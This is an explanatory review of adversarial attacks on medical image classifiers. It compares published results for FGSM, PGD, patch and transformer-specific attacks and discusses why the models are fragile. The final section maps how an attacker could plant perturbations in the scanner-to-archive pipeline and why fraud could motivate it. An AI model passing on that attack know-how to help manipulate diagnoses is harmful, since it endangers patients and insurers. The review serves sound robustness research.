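On a two-class task, an accuracy near zero means that the model labels almost every sick patient healthy and almost every healthy patient sick. Anyone who knew about the attack could reverse each answer and recover nearly all the correct diagnoses. A perturbation that only hid the signs of disease would instead reduce the model to random guessing, which gives an accuracy of about 50% when half the patients are sick.

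This happens because the attacker uses the correct label to choose the direction of the attack, so the model's output after the attack still depends on the true diagnosis, but inversely.

When the classes are unequal, the accuracy of a program that ignores the image depends on how often it answers "no finding". If 6 of every 100 X-rays show a pneumothorax, that accuracy can be anywhere from 6% to 94%. Accuracy would therefore have to fall below 6%, not just below 50%, to prove on its own that the answers were reversed. The AUC is easier to interpret because uninformative scores give 0.5 whatever the share of sick patients.

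Finlayson and colleagues also tested patches, which are visible pictures pasted over part of the image, so the limit on each pixel's change does not apply. As a control, they made patches from the ordinary medical images to which the model gave the highest probability of the target diagnosis. On chest X-rays, these control patches lowered accuracy only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.54, so the model could hardly rank patients any more. Patches optimised against the model reduced both accuracy and AUC to zero. An AUC of zero means that the model's ranking was fully reversed, with every patient who had the condition ranked below every patient who did not.

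*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) reports that PGD reduced a model's accuracy on brain scans from 92.4% to 7.65%. The second figure is almost exactly the model's original error rate, as if the attack had corrected its mistakes while making its right answers wrong.

### What the chest X-ray model could do before the attack

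The pneumothorax classifier of Ma and colleagues had an accuracy of 93.99% but an AUC of only 0.6125. Taken at face value, that AUC means it ranked patients only a little better than chance.

However, Ma and colleagues seem to have calculated the printed AUCs from the model's yes-or-no answers instead of its probabilities, which are normally used. An AUC calculated this way is the average of sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model gets right) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it gets right).

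Their skin results fit this explanation. Suppose the 533 images comprise one class of 398 and another of 135, and the model classifies 385 and 82 of them correctly. Accuracy is then 87.62%, and the average of the two per-class accuracies is 78.74%, which match the printed accuracy and AUC. If PGD leaves one of the 385 and one of the 82 correct, accuracy over those 467 images is 0.43% and the per-class average is 0.74%, which also match the printed values. The same counts reproduce the skin results for the other three attacks.

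If the chest X-ray figure has the same origin, sensitivity and specificity add up to 122.5%. Overall accuracy lies between the two rates, so specificity must be between 93.99% and 100%, and sensitivity between 22.5% and 28.5%. The model would then have missed about three in four collapsed lungs on unaltered X-rays.

At least 98% of the model's correct answers would have been "no finding". The fall from 93.99% to zero would then consist almost entirely of false alarms in healthy patients, and would be weak evidence of how easily an attacker could hide a real pneumothorax. The AUC of 0.61 would also not be directly comparable with the 0.94 that Finlayson and colleagues report for their pneumothorax model, unless they had calculated theirs the same way.

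Good models can collapse this way too. PGD reduced the AUC of their much better classifier to 0.000, which means that under attack it scored sick patients lower than healthy ones across the whole test set.

### The experiments of 2018

Finlayson and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 models for the same three tasks with 20 steps of PGD and ε = 0.02. Accuracy fell to 0% and the AUC to 0.000 on every task. The models' average confidence rose from between 90.4% and 96.1% on clean images, depending on the task, to 100% on these wrong answers.

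Perturbations built on a separately trained ResNet-50 were less effective, but they still did great damage.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under white-box PGD | Accuracy under transferred PGD | AUC under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.002 |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0.00% | 15.1% | 0.014 |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0.00% | 37.9% | 0.071 |

The skin model still classified 37.9% of the transferred images correctly, but its AUC was 0.071, meaning that it now ranked benign images above malignant ones in about 93% of pairs. The remaining accuracy is therefore not evidence of partial robustness.

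The paper reports no FGSM results, so it cannot show how much of the damage required 20 steps. Iteration may have added very little for the retinal and chest models. With a budget of 1/255, which is smaller than 0.02 on either of the usual pixel scales, FGSM almost completely broke Ma and colleagues' similar models.

Paschali and colleagues found much smaller drops in accuracy in the same year. Ma and colleagues call these drops marginal and variable, and note that the study used only small perturbations. In the same passage, they also cite Paschali and colleagues for a fall from above 87% to almost 0%. That matches Finlayson and colleagues' results, so the citation is probably a mistake.

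Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues ran their ten attacks on two standard chest X-ray networks. Together, the 2018 studies showed that medical classifiers were vulnerable, but the drop in accuracy varied too much with the network, the perturbation budget and the attack to summarize in a single figure.

### Two changes at once

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) extended the tests to models with more than two possible answers. They attacked a two-class melanoma model, an Inception v3 that grades diabetic retinopathy, and CheXNet, which gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each of 14 chest diseases. The table gives accuracy, with AUC in brackets.

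| Model | No attack | PGD, 1 step, ε = 2/255 | PGD, 4 steps, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 87.5% (0.744) | 10.8% (0.067) | 0.0% (0.000) |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 89.0% (0.971) | 19.0% (0.715) | 0.0% (0.263) |
| CheXNet | 86.5% (0.807) | 64.1% (0.562) | 45.5% (0.308) |

The right-hand column does not isolate the effect of iteration, because the budget doubled when the number of steps rose from one to four. Testing a single step with the larger budget, or four steps with the smaller one, would have separated the two effects.

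The retinopathy model still had an AUC of 0.263 even though every answer was wrong. This can happen with more than two classes, because the correct class can come second with a fairly high score. CheXNet, which gives 14 separate answers, kept more of its accuracy, and Xu and colleagues consider such models harder to attack. An attack has to change many of the answers to lower the average.

An attacker may need to change only a few diagnoses. One targeted attack lowered the model's predicted probability of fluid around the lungs from 95.02% to 0.02% and that of an enlarged heart from 97.16% to 0.52%. It also made the model report a mass with 97.51% probability and a hernia with 92.33%. That patient's report would be wrong regardless of the model's average accuracy over 14 diseases.

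Xu and colleagues also ran the four-step attack on five other melanoma networks, whose accuracy fell to between 15.30% and 52.79%. Their ResNet-50 kept 36.15% accuracy, but Ma and colleagues' ResNet-50 skin model misclassified nearly every image under 20 steps of PGD with a quarter of the nominal budget. The two models also differed in training and data, so the number of steps may explain only part of the gap. Still, 36.15% accuracy after four steps is weak evidence of robustness, because a longer search might have found many more harmful perturbations.

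The comparison attack used a trained generator, a network that produces a perturbation in one pass without following the gradient for each new image. With a perturbation limit of 7, apparently in grey levels, the original melanoma model still classified 30.1% of validation images correctly. Four steps of PGD had reduced that accuracy to 0.0% with a smaller limit of 4.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

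Recent papers often treat it as settled that iterative attacks work better than single-step ones. For example, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *LatAtk* that iterative versions of FGSM succeed more often than FGSM itself but require more computation. New medical measurements mostly support this, with some exceptions.

*Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (Deem, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that sort brain MRI scans into three types of tumour. Two of them, BrainNet and Dilation3, are variants of ResNet. The table gives the lowest accuracy of each when the perturbations came from a related network. These results are for models trained on reduced images, without the random flips and rotations that developers often add to training data.

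| Transferred attack | BrainNet | Dilation3 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 64.19% | 59.98% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03, 10 steps of 0.003 | 64.31% | 61.09% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03, 20 steps of 0.0075 | 58.36% | 60.35% |

Pixel values in these images run from 0 to 1, so the budgets are about 13 grey levels for FGSM and 8 for PGD. PGD therefore needed only three-fifths of FGSM's budget to do about as much damage. Increasing the combined length of PGD's steps from one to five times its budget lowered BrainNet's accuracy by another six percentage points, but Dilation3's by less than one. Transfer attacks are a poor test of how much iteration adds, because the extra steps fit the perturbation to the surrogate model rather than the target.

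These networks also withstood a single-step white-box FGSM attack far better than the models of Ma and colleagues. With ε = 0.03, Dilation3 still classified about 63% of the reduced images correctly, even though each pixel could change by almost eight grey levels. This left ample room for a white-box PGD attack to lower accuracy further.

On chest X-rays, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports that FGSM, PGD and a Carlini-Wagner attack all substantially weakened three different architectures, in several cases to an AUC near 0.5, the level expected from guessing. A partly successful attack can produce the same AUC without destroying the information in the image, because the AUC falls through 0.5 towards zero as the attack reverses more of the model's ranking.

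FGSM's noise was also easier to see than PGD's in the example X-rays. This is plausible because PGD can change some pixels by less than the full budget. Accuracy does not measure this advantage of iteration. The paper's own attack, which uses a text-guided image generator, lowered the AUC more than PGD did on all three architectures.

In some published tests, PGD does less harm than FGSM. The 2025 paper *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* reports such results for models that outline organs and lesions instead of assigning a diagnosis. It measures success with the Dice score, the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, where 100% is a perfect match. On skin images with ε = 0.01, FGSM reduced the score from 92.27% to 84.38%, but PGD reduced it only to 89.34%. On images of bowel polyps, PGD with ε = 0.03 left a higher score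 than FGSM with ε = 0.01.

When an iterative attack does less damage than FGSM, that is a reason to check the attack before drawing conclusions about the model. PGD with one step of size ε and no random start is the same as FGSM, so an iterative attack that tries this step and keeps the most harmful image it finds can never do worse. The attack's steps may add up to much less than the budget, or it may maximise a loss that does not closely follow the Dice score. The same problems can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

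### Pathology slides, where one step did almost as well

The main exception among classifiers comes from Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. They trained one ResNet to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on microscope slides and another to distinguish two types of stomach cancer. PGD with ε = 0.0015 reduced the AUC from 0.960 to 0.429 for kidney cancer and from 0.782 to 0.000 for stomach cancer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit on the change to each pixel is less than half a grey level.

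They then compared attacks on 450 tiles, small squares cut from the kidney slides. The success rate is the share of tiles on which the attack changed the network's prediction.

| ε | FGSM success rate | PGD success rate | Extra tiles changed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 13.33% | 14.44% | 5 |
| 0.00075 | 32.67% | 34.67% | 9 |
| 0.0015 | 46.00% | 50.22% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 64.22% | 64.00% | −1 |

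PGD took about 31 times as long as FGSM (2.51 seconds per image versus 0.08) but led to at most 19 more misclassified tiles. The difference in errors was also small on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that both attacks fooled much less often.

At the three small budgets, FGSM left many predictions unchanged, so a lack of predictions left to change can't fully explain why PGD added so little. With ε = 0.00025, FGSM failed on 390 tiles, and PGD changed only five more. The loss may have been close to linear over such a short distance, or the PGD settings may have been too weak to find better perturbations.

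The success rate may have had a ceiling well below 100%. At the larger budget of ε = 0.1, AutoAttack and Square, an attack that makes random changes and needs no gradients, both reached exactly 54.89%. This could be because the network classified only 54.89% of the tiles correctly and these attacks skipped the rest. If so, FGSM's 46.00% at ε = 0.0015 was out of a possible 54.89%, which left PGD less room to improve on it.

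FGSM may not be enough even when the perturbation budget is small. Ma and colleagues used a budget of 0.3/255 on chest X-rays, or about 0.0012, which is slightly below the 0.0015 in the pathology test if both apply to the same pixel scale. PGD's advantage over FGSM was 15.7 percentage points on the X-rays and 4.2 on the pathology tiles, although both studies attacked a ResNet-50.

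## Why are medical image models fragile, and are newer architectures sturdier?

Smaller perturbations are often enough to fool classifiers of medical images than classifiers of everyday photographs, though the best-known comparison exaggerates the difference. Researchers have attributed this fragility to the texture of tissue, the size of the networks and a reliance on patterns too faint for people to see. The evidence is strongest for the reliance on faint patterns, which also makes photograph classifiers fragile. Vision transformers resist very small perturbations better than older networks in some tests, but this advantage shrinks or disappears under larger perturbations and attacks designed for transformers.

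### Medical images and everyday photographs

Ma and colleagues measured how hard a model is to attack by the smallest ε at which nearly all attacks succeed. Their iterative attacks needed an ε below 1/255 on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. They write that attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs often need more than 8/255, and conclude that medical images are much easier to attack.

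The figure for medical images comes from untargeted attacks, while the figure for photographs comes from work by Kurakin and colleagues on targeted ones. The distinction matters on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce one specific label.

Untargeted attacks defeat models trained on photographs with perturbations far smaller than 8/255. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a ResNet-50 that classified 76.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack with ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, its accuracy fell to 17.8%, and at 4/255 it was zero.

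The pneumothorax classifier's accuracy fell to 0.56% under PGD at a similar budget, 0.3/255. The photograph model therefore kept 23% of its correct answers, compared with 0.6% for the X-ray model. This gap supports Ma and colleagues, especially because an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong answer and ImageNet has far more of them. But the comparison covers only one model of each kind, and the X-ray model probably missed about three in four collapsed lungs before any attack.

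A fairer comparison uses the same network design for every kind of image. Researchers trained five separate models using VGG16, a 16-layer network. Three recognise cancer, in lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans respectively, and the other two classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers then attacked all five models using PGD with the same settings.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.004 |
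|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 25.6% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 23.9% |
| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.1% | 71.9% |

The damage to the medical models was greater than the percentages suggest. In each medical row, accuracy under attack is close to the model's original error rate (24.6% for CT, 23.6% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI). PGD therefore seems to have reversed nearly every answer, as it did on other two-class models. Most attacks on the photograph model needed an ε above 0.01, at least two and a half times as much as on the medical models, and most attacks on the digit model needed more than 0.07.

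However, equal values of ε may not have meant equal changes in brightness. The researchers rescaled the medical pixels to unit variance, so an ε of 0.004 was 0.4% of the standard deviation of the pixel values. If that standard deviation was 50 grey levels, ε was 0.2 of a grey level, and it would have been smaller in a collection with less contrast.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. When the researchers removed the 20% of test images whose predictions PGD could change most easily, accuracy on the remaining CT images rose by 5.9 percentage points, so the model had classified only about half of the removed CT images correctly. A task with many doubtful cases gives an attacker many easy targets, whatever the images show. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the MRI model had the highest clean accuracy of the medical models and its accuracy still collapsed under attack.

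### Textured tissue and a steep loss

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the fragility of medical models. The first comes from saliency maps, which use the input gradient to show where small changes affect the model's output most. On some medical images, these sensitive regions were much larger than on photographs. Ma and colleagues suggest that the rich texture of tissue makes the network respond to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which an attacker can alter to change the output. They call this only a partial explanation, since photographs can have complex textures too.

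Ma and colleagues give more weight to the size of the networks. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, but a medical task may have only two. The activations in an intermediate layer of their medical models formed simple patterns, while those for photographs had complex shapes. They concluded that the medical tasks didn't need such a large network and that the excess capacity made the loss rise steeply around each image.

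To show this steepness, they moved images in two directions at once:

x + ε₁ · g + ε₂ · g′

Here g is the sign of the model's own input gradient, and g′ is a direction taken from separately trained surrogate models. They raised ε₁ and ε₂ from 0 to 8/255 and plotted the loss at each combination. The loss surfaces were extremely steep for medical images and nearly flat for photographs.

A more confident network can have a steeper loss plot without being easier to fool. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by ten makes the loss on a clearly misclassified image about ten times as large, but it changes neither the model's diagnoses nor the smallest perturbation that would alter them. Even where the steepness does reflect fragility, the plots don't show that excess capacity caused it, because Ma and colleagues didn't vary the size of the network.

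### Does a smaller network help?

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared networks of different sizes on the same three tasks: detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, detecting melanoma on skin images, and classifying retinal scans as normal or as one of three conditions. The scans came from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image the retina in cross-section. The researchers trained four ResNets with 8 to 50 layers and a plain five-layer network called CBR-LargeT, each ten times per task.

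The table shows the average accuracy of models without adversarial training under 20 steps of PGD. The budgets must be in grey levels, because pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 and a budget of 1 on that scale would allow any image.

| Task and budget | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 1 level | 88.37% | 15.07% | 7.10% | 0.43% | 0.83% |
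| Skin, 0.1 level | 92.63% | 53.30% | 38.17% | 41.83% | 43.63% |
| Retinal OCT, 2 levels | 78.35% | 55.85% | 35.23% | 37.98% | 36.13% |

All five networks were 95% to 98% accurate on clean images. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that anyone without the means to defend a model should pick the smallest network that performs adequately.

Most of the effect comes from CBR-LargeT, though. Among the ResNets, the smallest did best under PGD, but the three larger ones followed no consistent order. ResNet-50 was more robust than ResNet-20 on skin images and about equally robust on retinal scans. Under FGSM, ResNet-50 did better than ResNet-8 on the retinal scans, with 68.65% accuracy against 63.85%. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose the ε for each task that gave the widest margin between the most and least robust networks, so the results show the effect at its largest.

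CBR-LargeT also has few layers, but they are large. Its filters cover 7 by 7 pixels, and each layer has twice as many filters as the one before, starting from 32. The model has about 8.5 million weights, a third of the roughly 25 million in a standard ResNet-50. A ResNet-8 with ordinary 3-by-3 filters can have far fewer. CBR-LargeT lacks a ResNet's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. This difference or the filter size could explain the result just as well as the model's size.

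Rodriguez and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD, so their results don't rule out gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attacker.

Their results for adversarially trained networks seem to contradict the advice to choose a small model. Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it. This table gives accuracy under PGD for the four ResNets trained that way.

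| Task and budget | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 10 levels | 82.14% | 74.05% | 72.96% | 61.11% |
| Skin, 1 level | 82.37% | 74.49% | 80.01% | 74.92% |
| Retinal OCT, 4 levels | 47.28% | 62.56% | 57.06% | 67.95% |

Among adversarially trained networks tested on retinal scans, the largest was the most robust and the smallest was the least. The advice to use a small network concerns models without adversarial training, so these results don't refute it, but they show that a small network's advantage can reverse with adversarial training.

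Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained network with the highest clean accuracy will usually be the most robust. On retinal scans, ResNet-50 had the highest clean accuracy, 88.67%, and was the most robust. But ResNet-8 had the second-highest clean accuracy, 78.12%, and the lowest accuracy under attack.

Researchers also disagree about what earlier work by Mądry and colleagues implies. Ma and colleagues cite it for the idea that an overly complex network on a simple task produces a steep loss, while Rodriguez and colleagues cite it for the view that greater capacity is crucial to robustness. The medical results don't settle this disagreement because the networks compared always differed in more than size.

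### Patterns that predict the diagnosis but are easy to reverse

Another explanation concerns the features a network learns, which are properties it computes from the image, such as the presence of a bright mass. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with that class after the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if the perturbation makes it correlate with a different class.

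An invented example shows how a feature can be reliable and still easy to reverse. Suppose a faint pattern covers all 50,176 pixels of an X-ray. In sick patients it brightens half the pixels and darkens the other half by 0.5 of a grey level, and in healthy patients it does the opposite. Random variation of 20 levels per pixel hides the pattern from a radiologist. A network that averages over the whole image reduces that variation to about 0.09 of a level, so it can detect the pattern almost perfectly. An attacker can turn a sick patient's pattern into a healthy one's by changing each pixel by one level, which turns +0.5 into −0.5 and vice versa. The same change would barely alter a mass that is 60 levels brighter than its surroundings.

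Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether medical classifiers learn such features. They used five small-image collections: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal OCT scans, CT images of organs and breast ultrasound. For each collection they

1. trained a network on the original images;
2. picked a random class for every training image that the network classified correctly, and used 100 steps of PGD with ε = 4/255 to make the network give that answer;
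3. labelled the altered image with the random class;
4. trained a new network on these altered images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

To a radiologist, the altered training set would look like the original images with random labels. Visible anatomy no longer predicted the label, so the new network could learn only from the features PGD had changed.

The new networks still did far better than chance. Balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) was 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%. The networks had learned faint patterns that occur in unaltered images and help predict the diagnosis.

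Under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, the accuracy of all these networks fell to 0%. Networks trained normally on the original images also scored 0%, except for one correct answer on one dataset. Adversarially trained networks, which rely mainly on robust features, kept an accuracy between 57% and 74%.

| Images | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
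| Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| Retinal OCT | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| CT of organs | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Giving up non-robust features lowered accuracy on clean images. On tissue slides, a network trained in the usual way reached 88.55%, more than 12 percentage points above the adversarially trained one. When Mouton and colleagues degraded the test images with blur, noise, contrast changes and similar effects, the usual network averaged only 24.89% on tissue slides, while the adversarially trained one averaged 45.78%. Adversarially trained networks did better on degraded images in every collection except the chest X-rays.

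This experiment tests a cause of fragility more directly than saliency maps or loss plots do. It doesn't explain why medical models might be more fragile than photograph models, because earlier researchers had found useful non-robust features in photographs too. Mouton and colleagues used only one type of network and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Larger scans may contain more faint patterns, or larger visible signs that make those patterns less important.

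### Vision transformers on pathology slides

The medical networks discussed so far are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image and combine local patterns layer by layer. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then uses self-attention to update each patch's numbers with information from every other patch, weighted by relevance scores that the network computes.

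Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained a ViT for the same kidney-cancer task as their ResNet. The two networks performed almost equally well on clean slides, but PGD harmed the ResNet much more.

| ε | Grey levels, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | ResNet AUC | ViT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

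At the largest of these budgets, the ResNet ranked patients worse than chance, while the ViT still ranked most of them correctly. The ViT also resisted the other gradient attacks and the gradient-free Square attack better than the ResNet did, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for its advantage. On single tiles, the ResNet's attack success rate was at most about ten times the ViT's, and under PGD at ε = 0.0015 it was 3.5 times as high, so the abstract's claim that ViTs are "orders of magnitude more robust" is an overstatement.

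Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues considered whether the ViT was more robust because of its size or pretraining. They tested BiT, a CNN with more parameters and more pretraining than the ResNet. They describe BiT as even more vulnerable than the ResNet, but their results are mixed. At ε = 0.0015, AutoAttack changed more of BiT's predictions than the ResNet's (56.89% against 48.67%), but PGD changed fewer (45.56% against 50.22%). BiT was much less robust than the ViT under both attacks, which suggests that size and pretraining alone don't explain the ViT's advantage.

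The ViT's input gradients were smaller, so the same perturbation would raise its loss less. Its internal representations also separated the cancer types more clearly and kept more of that separation under attack. These observations fit the result but don't show which property of the ViT caused it.

If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the changes allowed by all three budgets in the table were too small to be preserved in an 8-bit file. In that case, the comparison applies to an attacker who can change the values just before they enter the network, not to one who alters stored 8-bit files.

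Adversarial training also changed the ranking of the models. At ε = 0.0015, an adversarially trained ResNet had an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.906 for the adversarially trained ViT and 0.827 for the ordinary ViT.

### Larger budgets

At ε = 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, PGD changed 64.00% of the ResNet's tile predictions and 60.89% of the ViT's. AutoAttack changed slightly more of the ViT's predictions than of the ResNet's. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues consider attacks this strong less relevant in practice because a person may notice them.

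In the same study's visibility test, one doctor looked at three tiles with perturbations of 50 different strengths and began to notice the noise at about ε = 0.19 (48 grey levels) for the ResNet and 0.13 (33 grey levels) for the ViT. One observer and three tiles give only a rough estimate, but an attacker might be able to change pixels by much more than 0.38 of a level without being noticed. The published comparison has no results between 0.38 and 25.5 levels, so it doesn't show where the ViT loses its advantage.

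Tests on photographs fill part of this gap. Bai and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer of similar size and accuracy. *ProTransformer* (2024) reports PGD results for several transformers on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy and gives perturbation budgets in grey levels.

| Model and images | Clean | About ¼ level | 1 level | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
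| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.9% | 17.8% | – | 0.0% | – |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet | 76.8% | 22.1% | – | 0.0% | – |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 98.74% | – | 34.61% | 1.83% | 0.26% |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 98.30% | – | 14.89% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| BeiT, CIFAR-10 | 97.87% | – | 6.81% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On ImageNet, the transformer led by 4.3 percentage points when the perturbation was a quarter of a grey level, but had no lead at four levels. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of one level removed most of each transformer's accuracy. Pathology models could behave differently, but these figures give no reason to expect an undefended transformer to withstand perturbations of several grey levels.

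Training also affects the comparison between the two networks. Bai and colleagues point out that earlier papers compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a ViT with 86 million, and trained the two differently. When they adversarially trained networks of similar size, DeiT-S had 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and the ResNet-50 had 26.41%. They then replaced the ResNet's ReLU units with the smoother GELU units that transformers normally use, and its accuracy rose to 35.51%, about the same as DeiT-S's.

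Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used BiT to examine size and pretraining, but it does not control for activation units or training recipe. A difference in either could still account for part of the ViT's lead on kidney slides.

Other medical results show the opposite. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a ViT had the highest accuracy on clean images of skin disease but did worse under attack than two CNNs, ResNet-50 and VGG16. Adversarial training raised the ViT's accuracy on adversarial images from 27.6% to 90.0%.

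### Attacks designed for transformers

FGSM and PGD can attack any network with usable gradients, but they spread small changes over the whole image and don't account for self-attention. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concentrated the perturbation in a single patch. DeiT-S divides an image into 196 patches, so one patch is about 0.5% of the image.

Patch-Fool first adds up the attention each image patch receives from the other patches in the network's fifth layer, and selects the patch with the highest total. It then changes that patch's pixels over 250 iterations to increase both the classification loss and the attention the patch receives. The basic version doesn't limit the change to each pixel, so it can leave a visible square of noise.

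Under PGD with a budget of a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-S was 18.70 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. The order reversed when Fu and colleagues altered one patch without limiting how much its pixels could change, with accuracy falling to 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. Because ResNet-50 has no attention scores, they chose its patch by finding the one with the largest input gradients.

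They also repeated the attack with a limit on each pixel. This version shows how the comparison depends on the budget.

| Budget within the patches | DeiT-S, one patch | ResNet-50, one patch | DeiT-S, four patches | ResNet-50, four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 66.83% | 51.16% | 28.33% | 15.02% |
| 16 levels | 60.62% | 43.71% | 7.25% | 5.85% |
| 32 levels | 45.83% | 35.18% | 0.64% | 2.44% |
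| 128 levels | 14.50% | 24.64% | 0.00% | 0.41% |

The transformer's lead disappeared between 16 and 32 levels with four patches, but lasted past 32 with one. The results also depended on how concentrated the changes were. When Fu and colleagues altered 0.5% of the image's pixels, all in one patch, DeiT-S had 7.89% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 24.00%. When they allowed the same number of altered pixels anywhere in the image, DeiT-S kept 3.57% and ResNet-50 only 0.16%.

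Patch-Fool shows that a transformer's robustness to PGD doesn't necessarily extend to other kinds of perturbation. But a medical viewer might notice the attack's noisy square, so we can't conclude that an invisible attack would reverse the pathology results. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also reports that transformers lose more accuracy than ResNets when an attacker subtly alters an image's phase, which determines where its wave-like components line up.

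More recently, Ou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AMGAA*, trained a generator that works within a small pixel budget and concentrates its perturbation on the patches a transformer attends to most. Across the ImageNet models they attacked by transfer, it produced the chosen wrong label 43.2% of the time on average. They say it is controversial whether transformers are consistently more robust than CNNs.

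An attack can also target a transformer's internal representation instead of its final answer. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) notes that medical studies reporting greater resilience in ViTs had used attacks developed for CNNs. The paper used gradients to alter a medical image imperceptibly until its representation matched that of a different image. A diagnostic layer that receives only this representation cannot distinguish the two images. The paper found this weakness in several medical models and datasets.

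## Could an attack succeed against a system in clinical use?

To attack a system in clinical use, someone has to alter an image before the model reads it, usually without access to the model's gradients. The change also has to survive storage and go unnoticed. Researchers have met several of these conditions in experiments on research models. In one case, a single fixed pattern disrupted many models. The damage varies widely and depends heavily on how closely the target resembles the surrogate model used to build the perturbation.

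### From the scanner to the model

Hospital scanners usually save images in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and send them to an archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Diagnostic software fetches an image from the archive, resizes it, rescales its pixel values and passes it to the model. The result goes to a doctor, an insurer or the patient's record. An attacker could interfere at any of these points, but would need different access for each.

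| Where the attacker acts | Access needed | What the perturbation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the image exists | Physical access to the lens, slide or cover slip | Work on images the attacker has never seen |
| Scanner or its workstation | An operator's account or compromised software | Survive saving to a file |
| Hospital network or archive | Permission to change files, not just read them | Survive saving to a file |
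| Submission to an insurer or outside expert | The sender's ordinary access | Survive saving to a file |
| Software that prepares the model's input | Control of the computer that runs the model | Nothing more, and it can be smaller than one grey level |

For the first route, Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who fixes an adversarial patch to a camera lens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, suggest that someone could build a pattern into glass slides or cover slips during manufacture. They added their test pattern to digital images, so it is not yet known whether the pattern would survive manufacture and scanning.

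Medical image archives are often poorly protected. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, cite an investigation that found more than 45 million images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. They add that the DICOM standard predates concern about cybersecurity and leaves serious security gaps. Open access to images would help an attacker train a surrogate model. Planting a perturbation requires more access, because the attacker must be able to replace the stored file.

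An attacker who controls the computer running the model has little need for an adversarial example, since they could change the diagnosis directly. Perturbations are most useful to someone who can submit images but cannot alter the model or its output, such as a clinic that sends scans to an insurer's software.

### Who would gain from a wrong answer?

Finlayson and colleagues argue that some of these people have a strong motive. They put US health spending at about $3.3 trillion in 2016 and cite an estimate that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to diagnostic codes, and some clinics already choose codes that bring in more money than the patient's condition justifies. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to respond by requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they pay. Anyone who could manipulate that algorithm without being noticed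 could then influence what insurers pay.

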